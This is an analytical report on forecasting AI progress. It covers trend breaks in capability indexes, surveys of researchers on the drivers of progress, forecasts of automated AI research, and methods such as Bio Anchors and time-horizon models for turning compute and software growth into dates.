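Another LessWrong user, dprkay, redrew METR's chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) to see how much the trend lines depend on the choice of models. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, so the first Mythos model could have caused a single jump without a lasting change in pace. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The factor is 1.69 if the faster slope begins ten weeks after an early version of the first Mythos model, to allow time for researchers to benefit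 from it.

These differences are small in a chart of the past, but they grow in a forecast. Suppose an index had been rising 15 points a year and then gained 15 points in six months.

| Reading of the last six months | Total gain two years after the break |
|---|---|
| A jump of 7.5 points, then 15 a year as before | 37.5 |
| A jump of 3 points, then 24 a year | 51 |
| No jump, 30 a year | 60 |

All three readings agree exactly on the first six months.

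Without the Mythos models, the line is even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. That rate can't last if the Mythos models improve by only 27 to 29 points a year, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up partly through distillation from Mythos. If so, their steep line partly reflects how fast knowledge is transferred between one company's models.

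dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. Hiring may have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another researcher's favoured explanation was a factor other than AI, which the public version leaves out. The error bars are also wide enough that dprkay doesn't rule out noise.

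### Google DeepMind's account of Argon

Google DeepMind explained its own above-trend model differently. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory credited to more compute and organisational investment.

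A jump in spending can put one model above the trend line without changing the slope, and dprkay considers this possibility for Mythos. To check it, outsiders would need to know Argon's training compute, including reinforcement learning, and compare its score with what the old relationship between compute and capability predicts. "Organisational investment" is harder to test because it could mean more staff, better coordination or a decision to give one project most of the chips.

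The laboratory hasn't kept to a single explanation either. In an interview that The News International reported in late November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. A major contribution from AI is compatible with a steady internal index if other sources of progress are getting harder to find, but a forecaster would form very different expectations from the two statements. Laboratories' statements can suggest causes, but without the underlying figures they are weak evidence of how much each cause contributed.

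### How to test an acceleration

Much of the disagreement above comes from explaining a change in trend before establishing which trend changed. An analyst can avoid this by working in the following order.

1. Compare a single straight line with a line that changes slope, a line with a jump and a line with both. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst gets to choose the second slope and the date of the break. To see whether the improvement means anything, generate many artificial datasets from a straight line with the same amount of noise, search each for its best break, and count how often one as large as the real one appears.
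2. Refit without the most influential models, and then with only the largest models or only the public ones. If a few releases create the bend, report the acceleration as provisional.
3. Look for the same break in a measure with different weaknesses. For loss, use several texts and correct for the tokenizer. For benchmarks, include some that developers haven't targeted. Two indexes built from the same tests don't count as independent confirmation.
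4. Draw the trend separately for each developer. A change in which company leads can bend the frontier even if no company has sped up.
5. Plot capability against total training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning shown separately, and note how much computation the model used to answer. If the points stay on the old curve, greater spending explains the bend. A jump at one model calls for a check on its size first.
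6. Date the causes. For each important method, find out when researchers discovered it and when it first went into a released model, and compare both dates with the spread of AI tools inside the laboratory. A method from 2024 in a model from 2026 is evidence of a backlog.
7. Before the next models come out, write down what each explanation predicts for them. A backlog predicts that the fast phase will end. Scaling up reinforcement learning predicts slower gains once it takes up a large share of compute, unless the total grows faster. If AI assistance is the main cause, gains at fixed compute should keep speeding up as the assistants improve, including in work that has little to do with reinforcement learning.

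## Asking researchers what drove progress

People who work on AI have seen its progress firsthand, and some have seen results that their employers will never publish, so several surveys have asked them what drove that progress. Their answers can't replace measurements, but forecasters often rely on expert opinion where measurements disagree.

In two early surveys, researchers came close to asking experts to attribute AI progress, as Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) recount in *Resource Democratization*. Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts what might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Some algorithmic approaches ranked highest, followed by computation and then data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) asked how unlimited compute would affect progress, and most experts predicted that progress would increase by at least 50 percent. The 2019 survey had no comparable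 question about data or talent.

### How much less progress would there have been?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked the most direct questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It emailed about 4,270 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them answered at least part of the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Each person received a random subset of the questions.

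Five questions each described a hypothetical past with less of one input to AI progress and ended with "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

| Input | Change to imagine | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Half as much, such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000 | 25% |
| Cheaper hardware | The cost of computing falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
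| Training sets | Half as much effort on their size and availability | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much, such as $10 million a year per laboratory instead of $20 million | 35% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, with conceptual insights perhaps half as frequent | 50% |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated these questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Respondents again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. Opinions about every input varied widely. Many more people than expected answered 0 or 100 percent, and Grace and colleagues think this may mean that some misunderstood the questions.

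The five changes aren't equally large, so the medians can't be used to rank the inputs. Halving a budget throughout a decade doesn't change how fast it grows. If training compute grows 4x a year, a laboratory with half as much is only six months behind. Halving the rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect because the loss compounds. At 3x a year, software efficiency grows 59,000-fold in ten years, but at half that rate on a log scale it grows only 243-fold.

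The answer about hardware is also surprisingly high. If computing per dollar grows 1.5x a year, the cost of computing takes 7.4 years to fall 20-fold. Training compute growing 4x a year rises about 28,000-fold in that time, mostly because developers spend more. With the same spending but only a 5-fold fall in cost, it would still have risen about 7,000-fold. On a log scale, that is 14 percent less growth, far below the median answer of 60 percent.

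The respondents could still be right. Expensive chips might have put off investors or kept researchers from running the experiments that led to better algorithms. But if respondents included those effects, their 60 percent covers much more than hardware.

### Why the losses don't add up to 100 percent

The five medians add up to 220 percent. Dividing each by 220 would give shares that mean very little, such as 27 percent for hardware.

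Suppose three inputs produced 100 points of progress. If hardware contributed 50 points, algorithms 30 and data 20, and none of them affected the others, halving an input's contribution loses half of its points. If progress is instead proportional to the product of the three inputs, halving any one of them halves the total.

| Input halved | Loss if the inputs add separately | Loss if the inputs multiply |
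|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 25% | 50% |
| Algorithms | 15% | 50% |
| Data | 10% | 50% |
| Sum | 50% | 150% |

Both sums are correct. In the second version, asking about a fourth essential input, such as electricity, would add another 50 percent to the sum, even though past progress would be the same.

AI Impacts' medians for hardware, training sets and algorithms add up to 160 percent, close to the second version. Perhaps researchers believe that each input is nearly useless without the others, or perhaps many of them answered "half" because the question asked about half of something. We can't tell which from the medians, and the median for each input may come from a different person.

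The other two inputs overlap with these three. Funding pays for hardware and researchers, and researchers find the algorithms, so the 220 percent includes some contributions more than once. Survey respondents had no stated rule for dividing joint gains, whereas Shapley shares, such as those MIT FutureTech reports for language models, do follow one.

### The CSET survey

Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States in spring and summer 2022. They found the researchers through publications in 20 leading journals and conferences and through industry job profiles. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

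Respondents rated how much they agreed that each of five factors had driven progress over the past decade, then did the same for the next decade. The table shows the share who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
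| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents rated each factor separately and could strongly agree with all five, and the percentages for the past decade add up to 202. The 59 percent in the first row is therefore the share who felt strongly about compute, not the share who considered it the main driver. That share was larger than for any other factor, but the survey doesn't show how much progress respondents thought compute had produced.

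The changes between the two columns are easier to interpret, because the same people answered in the same format. The only two statistically significant changes were in strong agreement, which fell by 19 points for compute and rose by 22 for algorithms. Researchers in 2022 evidently expected the balance to shift towards algorithms.

Gelles and colleagues also asked about respondents' own work. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. These answers are compatible with the table, because a developer may owe most of its past gains to compute and still find that another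 good engineer is the best use of the next dollar.

### Who answers, and what they know

Researchers may prefer explanations that make research look valuable, but the surveys give mixed evidence of this. When respondents looked back, they credited compute far more often than the number of researchers, and in AI Impacts' survey they estimated that halving research effort would have reduced progress the least. Algorithms came first only in answers about the next decade, which couldn't yet be checked against results. Those answers could reflect professional optimism or a reasonable belief that spending on compute couldn't keep growing so fast.

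Few respondents had worked with near-frontier compute. The CSET survey's top category for a respondent's most compute-intensive project was more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and Gelles and colleagues merged it with the category below because so few people had chosen either. The 100,000-plus GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra use that many GPU-hours in about five hours. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people from industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

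Heavier users of compute were more likely to agree that it had driven progress and would continue to do so. They may know more about what scaling can do. As Gelles and colleagues suggest, they may also have chosen compute-heavy research because they already believed that compute drives progress.

Respondents may also fail to separate data from algorithms, since, as Epoch AI notes, "algorithmic progress" commonly covers both. AI Impacts' question about training sets mentions their quality, and its question about algorithms mentions conceptual insights, so respondents could count a better data filter under either.

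Small changes in wording can also produce very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be automated. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues did not test alternative wordings of the questions about the causes of progress, so nobody knows how much those answers depend on wording.

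The survey questions from 2025 and 2026 that are closest to this topic are about future progress. In *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd reports that 76 percent of 475 researchers in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought adding compute and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is a judgement about whether scaling is enough, so a researcher could credit compute with 90 percent of past progress and still agree with the majority.

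### Interviews about automating research

A forecaster also needs to know how AI might change the inputs, above all by doing research engineering. A few interview studies cover this in more depth than a survey can. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes two earlier ones. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers about how the tasks in AI research differ and when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich and colleagues, in a study for Forethought, gave five researchers a scenario in which AI had fully automated AI research, and asked them what would still hold progress back and where the extra thinking would help most.

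Field and colleagues conducted 25 interviews in August and September 2025, including seven with researchers at frontier companies and four with people who had left such companies. Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. One company researcher said that a model very good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D".

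Others disagreed about that "almost". Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce plenty of both. On this view, AI could do most research engineering well before it could choose which experiments to run, so a forecast of when it will do the engineering shouldn't be used as a forecast of when it will choose the experiments.

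Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. This suggests that many researchers expect automated research to remain dependent on compute, but the counts measure only how often each subject came up, not how serious a limit it would be.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants said that people at the companies have watched old objections fail one after another, but also that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot.

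The interviews can't show which group is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had written about self-improving AI or attended related workshops. They recruited ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many researchers accept each one.

### Forecasts of a research speed-up

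In a pilot study reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about a threefold acceleration, in which AI would make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance of happening by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

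If effective compute had been growing 12x a year, a threefold acceleration would mean growth of 1,728x a year, or three years' growth in one. The pilot defined equal progress by how an imagined panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value, rather than by loss.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the forecast chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 rose to 18 percent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts had started at 20 percent. These forecasters thought the acceleration unlikely even with AI that capable. An analyst who infers explosive progress directly from automated research engineering therefore needs an argument that they didn't find convincing.

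Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys seem more open to the idea, but they were answering a different question. It asked them to assume that AI systems do nearly all research and development, without specifying when this would happen, and then asked whether technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance".

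### Forecasts of compute and efficiency

Forecasters can give inconsistent answers when they predict inputs and outcomes separately, as they did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast compute and efficiency, and some of those forecasts can be used as inputs to an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. The model gives a 53 percent chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 percent with the experts'. But when organisers later asked for that probability directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent and the experts 16 percent.

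Participants may have doubted that compute and efficiency are enough, which would be a reason to reject the model, or they may never have worked out what their own forecasts implied. Either way, an analyst who borrows a panel's forecasts of compute and efficiency can end up with a date that the panel would reject. The participants' inputs were also cautious compared with Epoch AI's defaults, which extrapolate past trends and give a 70 percent chance by 2050.

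The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey wave from late 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to draw 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17 percent a year. This rate can't be compared directly with the growth of AI compute, because these data centres also do other work and each generation of chips does more computation with the same power.

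In the same wave, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

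The most recent LEAP forecasts that bear on research engineering date from April and May 2026, since the next two waves dealt with risks and benefits. They concern METR's time horizon for software tasks, measured at 80 percent reliability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year AI handles 8-hour tasks |
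|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away.

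The experts' two median forecasts also imply that progress will become at least four times slower after 2026, though each looks reasonable alone. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours to 8 in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect this slowdown, but the medians alone don't show whether they did.

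For AGI, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. This is a forecast of a vote, which may come later than the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its account of LEAP's first results after readers objected that it presented forecasts of how many panellists would choose an answer as probabilities of the event.

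The 2026 wave also included a question about which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. This is close to asking what will drive progress, but the institute's highlights don't include the answers.

### A better question

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking for compute-equivalent gains. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 that reaches a stated score on a stated set of tests. Respondents would estimate how many times as much training compute the company would have needed to reach that score with:

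1. the training methods and the data of 2023
2. the methods of 2026 and the data of 2023
3. the methods of 2023 and the data of 2026.

If a respondent answers 50x, 10x and 8x, better methods alone cut the requirement from 50x to 10x, a 5x saving. Better data alone cuts it from 50x to 8x, a 6.25x saving. These savings multiply to about 31x, and the further factor of 1.6x needed to reach 50x requires both improvements. If that factor is split equally between them, methods account for 47 percent of the software gain on a log scale and data for 53 percent.

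Analysts can measure the growth of training compute, so respondents don't need to estimate it. If compute grew 20x over the same three years, the shares would be 43 percent for compute, 27 percent for methods and 30 percent for data. Readers who dislike the equal split can recalculate the shares from the three original answers.

A survey should define its categories carefully. It should say whether to count savings from using hardware more efficiently, as Dario Amodei did when he guessed 4x a year, and where to put data filters, synthetic data, the compute used to train teacher models and the extra computation a model uses when answering. Wording also matters when people estimate how much AI helps them at work, since METR (2026) notes that questions about value and speed can produce different answers.

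Respondents should give a range for each answer, such as the values they think have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being too high. Organisers should test at least two wordings of the questions, each on a random part of the sample. They should also ask about a few comparisons that someone has measured but not yet published, such as how much compute two training recipes need to reach the same score. If a respondent does badly on these, organisers have good reason to discount that person's other answers.

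The survey should ask each person the size of the largest training run they have worked on and report the answers separately by size. Few people have compared old and new methods at the frontier, and their employers may not let them discuss the results. Keeping the survey anonymous and publishing only medians and ranges would make it easier for them to answer. We would learn more about frontier training from thirty of these people than from another thousand conference authors.

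## Extrapolating the trends to a date

A forecaster who has chosen growth rates for compute and software can turn them into a date in four steps:

1. Define the event clearly enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened.
2. Estimate how much effective compute the event requires, as a multiple R of what the best models have today.
3. Project the yearly growth factors of training compute (c) and software efficiency (s).
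4. Solve for the number of years t in which effective compute grows R-fold.

If the growth factors stay constant, (c × s)^t = R, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / (ln c + ln s)

Research on attribution mostly helps with step 3, but steps 1 and 2 can change the forecast date more. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Accounting for such a speedup requires a different kind of model.

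### What "most research engineering" means

Research engineering is the practical work of AI research, such as writing training code, running and debugging experiments, and building data and evaluations. In an invented laboratory it consists of 20 kinds of task:

| Work | Kinds of task | Engineers' hours | Value to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 12 | 45% | 25% |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 5 | 25% | 20% |
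| Designing evaluations and checking results | 3 | 30% | 55% |

Suppose AI becomes able to do the tasks in the first row, then the second, then the third. The first row accounts for 60 percent of the kinds of task, but only 45 percent of the hours and 25 percent of the value. The first two rows together account for 70 percent of the hours, but only 45 percent of the value. If each row requires 30 times as much effective compute as the one above it, and effective compute grows 12x a year, AI can do half the work measured by hours 1.4 years later than half measured by kinds of task. Measured by value, it reaches half 2.7 years later than by kinds of task.

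The number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. (O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.) If the invented laboratory's list split every coding task in two, AI's share after the first row would be 75 percent instead of 60, with no change in what AI could do. Some tasks may also disappear. Epoch AI points out that AI researchers might not need to write summary memos if they can communicate with each other in other ways.

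Hours are easier to measure, but engineers stop spending hours on whatever AI takes over. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, and say that they may move towards checking AI's work. A time log from 2028 might show engineers busy all day even if AI was doing nearly everything they did in 2025. To avoid this, the forecaster has to use hours from a fixed earlier year.

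Economic value is probably the measure closest to what people care about, but nobody can observe the value of an afternoon's debugging. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI's effect on the whole economy weights jobs by their economic value. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted this way, to being able to do all of them. For AI companies, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking capital's share of research spending, which would rise if AI replaced staff but also if a company bought more chips for ordinary experiments.

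Other forecasters avoid percentages. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes two possible milestones: AI that speeds up research engineering about 2x, and AI that usually succeeds at tasks that would take a skilled engineer a full working day. Either could come first, because a company might get a 2x speed-up from AI that helps a little with everything but can't finish any task alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition needs no weights, but it covers only coding, and we'd have to guess what a company would do in a situation it will never face.

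A forecaster could define the event as AI at one leading laboratory completing tasks that took up more than half of research engineers' hours in 2025. The work must meet a standard the laboratory accepts, and people may only set the tasks, supervise and approve the results. That degree of independence is about a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The forecaster should also say whether the event happens when AI can do the work or when the laboratory uses it to do so, since adoption may take months.

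### A worked example

Suppose the event requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, training compute grows 4x a year, and software efficiency grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, and reaching the requirement takes ln(1,000) / ln(12) = 6.91 / 2.48, or 2.8 years. Counting from early December 2026, the event comes in September 2029.

The table shows how the waiting time in years depends on the two least certain numbers. Compute grows 4x a year throughout.

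| Effective compute required | Software 2x a year | Software 3x a year | Software 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x today's | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1,000x | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000x | 6.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

A fivefold disagreement about software moves the date by 1.4 years across the middle row, while the requirement moves it by 4.6 years down the middle column. The requirement could be anywhere from 10x to 1,000,000x. The range is this wide because nobody has trained a model that does most research engineering, which leaves little evidence to narrow it.

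A single date doesn't show this uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent to the three requirements and to the three software rates, and treats the two as independent. Adding up the probabilities of the nine cells gives a 38 percent chance that the event comes within two years, 63 percent within three and 81 percent within four, with a 6 percent chance that it takes more than six.

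### When the split changes the date

If every trend continues, the forecast depends only on the product c × s, so a forecaster confident that they will could skip attribution.

The split matters if compute growth slows, and so does how much of the 3x depends on growth in compute. Suppose only 1.2x a year would continue without that growth. The other 2.5x comes from scaling, and its logarithm shrinks in proportion when compute growth slows. These are the years needed for a 1,000-fold increase:

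| Growth of training compute | All 3x of software progress is independent | Only 1.2x is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2x a year | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| None | 6.3 | 38 |

Both columns fit the past equally well because compute grew 4x a year throughout, but their forecasts differ by more than thirty years if compute stops growing. Experiments that retrain old methods at several scales can help tell the two columns apart, but another regression on historical models probably can't.

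A later slowdown causes a shorter delay. If compute keeps growing 4x a year for two more years and then stops growing, effective compute will have grown 144-fold by then. The remaining sevenfold increase takes 1.8 years if effective compute then grows 3x a year, or 10.6 years if it grows 1.2x a year. Capabilities that need less than a 144-fold increase arrive on schedule at either rate.

### Biological anchors

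The best-known forecast of this kind based its compute requirement on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released it in 2020 with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, which warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". The forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a much bigger event than the automation of research engineering.

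Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and used several biological comparisons to answer. Epoch AI summarises the medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
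| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Useful feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Useful feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of compute. Cotra assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and software efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. These assumptions gave an 8 percent chance of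 transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as the median.

Cotra's estimate of software progress was far too low. It was based mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could directly optimise for an image benchmark but not for a transformative model that didn't yet exist. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, software efficiency grew about 200 percent a year rather than the estimated 30 percent, and matching AlexNet was an easy target that understated progress at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

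The table uses a simplified calculation to show how much the error mattered. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, required a 10¹¹-fold increase in effective compute. The calculation ignores the limits on spending and software, and the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025.

| Assumed growth | Effective compute per year | Year the anchor is reached |
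|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for after 2025 | 2.5x | 2048 |
| The same, with software at Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x | 3.1x | 2042 |
| The same, with software at 3x | 5.6x | 2035 |
| Compute and software both at the rates in the retrospective | 10.7x | 2031 |

Correcting software alone removes 13 of the 17 years. The last row is close to the date of 2030 that the forecaster John Crox got by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's 2023 model, an extension of Cotra's. (The retrospective says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, not 2.5x, perhaps because it includes the early 2020s.)

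The growth rate mattered more here than it does in the worked example because the required increase was so much larger. An error in the growth rate changes the waiting time by the same proportion whatever the size of the increase, so it shifts the date by more years when the wait is longer. The waiting times with software growing 2x and 10x a year differ by 1.4 years for a 1,000-fold increase and by 5.3 years for a 10¹¹-fold increase.

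The choice of anchor could have mattered just as much, since the anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, but leaves open whether this was good design or luck. We also don't know yet whether the average was right. A corrected date of 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but they use much the same trend data.

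Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating quantities like software efficiency as single values instead of ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, ranges might have shown how much depended on these quantities. The medians of the anchors covered thirteen orders of magnitude, while the input that turned out to be wrong had almost no range.

### The "Situational Awareness" extrapolation

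Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" estimated how much progress AGI would require by comparison with earlier models. The argument is summarized in a talk abstract on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, AI went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, and "unhobbling", such as turning chatbots into agents, brought further gains. Another four years of these trends should produce another jump of the same size, which made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

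The essay's best-known chart shows effective compute rising in a nearly straight line on a log scale and marks the level at which AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Epoch AI objects that compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and that any estimate of how much compute it would take for AI to match the best researchers has to rely on "vibes".

If the requirement is another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a higher estimate of past software progress doesn't change the forecast date, because it raises the growth rate and the requirement together. At half an order of magnitude a year for each input, effective compute grows 10x a year, so the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 10,000-fold and repeating it takes four years. If faster software progress had made effective compute grow 40x a year, the first jump would have been 2.56-million-fold, and repeating it would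 still take four years.

Errors in measuring software progress therefore affected Aschenbrenner's date much less than Cotra's. His date depended instead on growth staying steady, and on the assumption that one more jump would take AI from the level of a smart high-schooler to that of an AI researcher. No measurement of algorithms could confirm the second assumption, because school ages don't measure research ability. GPT-4 already had more knowledge than any high-schooler but was worse than most at staying on a task for a week.

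The compute projection roughly held up in its first year. By public estimates in June 2025, xAI's Grok 3 used about twice the compute implied by growth from GPT-4 at the projected rate, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models used about a third to a half of the projected amount.

### Time horizon and a compute slowdown

METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long people take to do them, offers a less subjective scale. The length of software tasks that AI completes half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster can extend this trend without modeling compute, but the forecast would then stay the same even if companies stopped buying chips.

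Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two trends. They start from two assumptions:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the software multiplier that converts it into effective compute, and E is the compute used for experiments. F is some function that they don't specify at first. In the second line, λ describes how much more experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

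growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1 percent rise in training compute with the same methods. All growth rates are logarithmic. Since both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If compute growth then halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

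Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With compute growing 4x a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven months. If compute grew 2x a year, the horizon would double every 13.6 months. The same slope implies that software efficiency, including post-training, grew about 3.5x a year.

#### How long the delays are

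Whitfill and colleagues estimate future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assume that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate and that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

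A slowdown delays higher milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. If the horizon doubled every 7 months until some date and every 14 months afterwards, each doubling still needed on that date would take 7 months longer. A milestone four doublings away would come 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would come 56 months late. A model's 80 percent horizon is shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone after the slowdown begins.

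#### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has no independent software progress. If compute stops growing, so does A in the long run, which is a more extreme case than the 38 years in the table above. The model therefore rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that the assumption is contestable.

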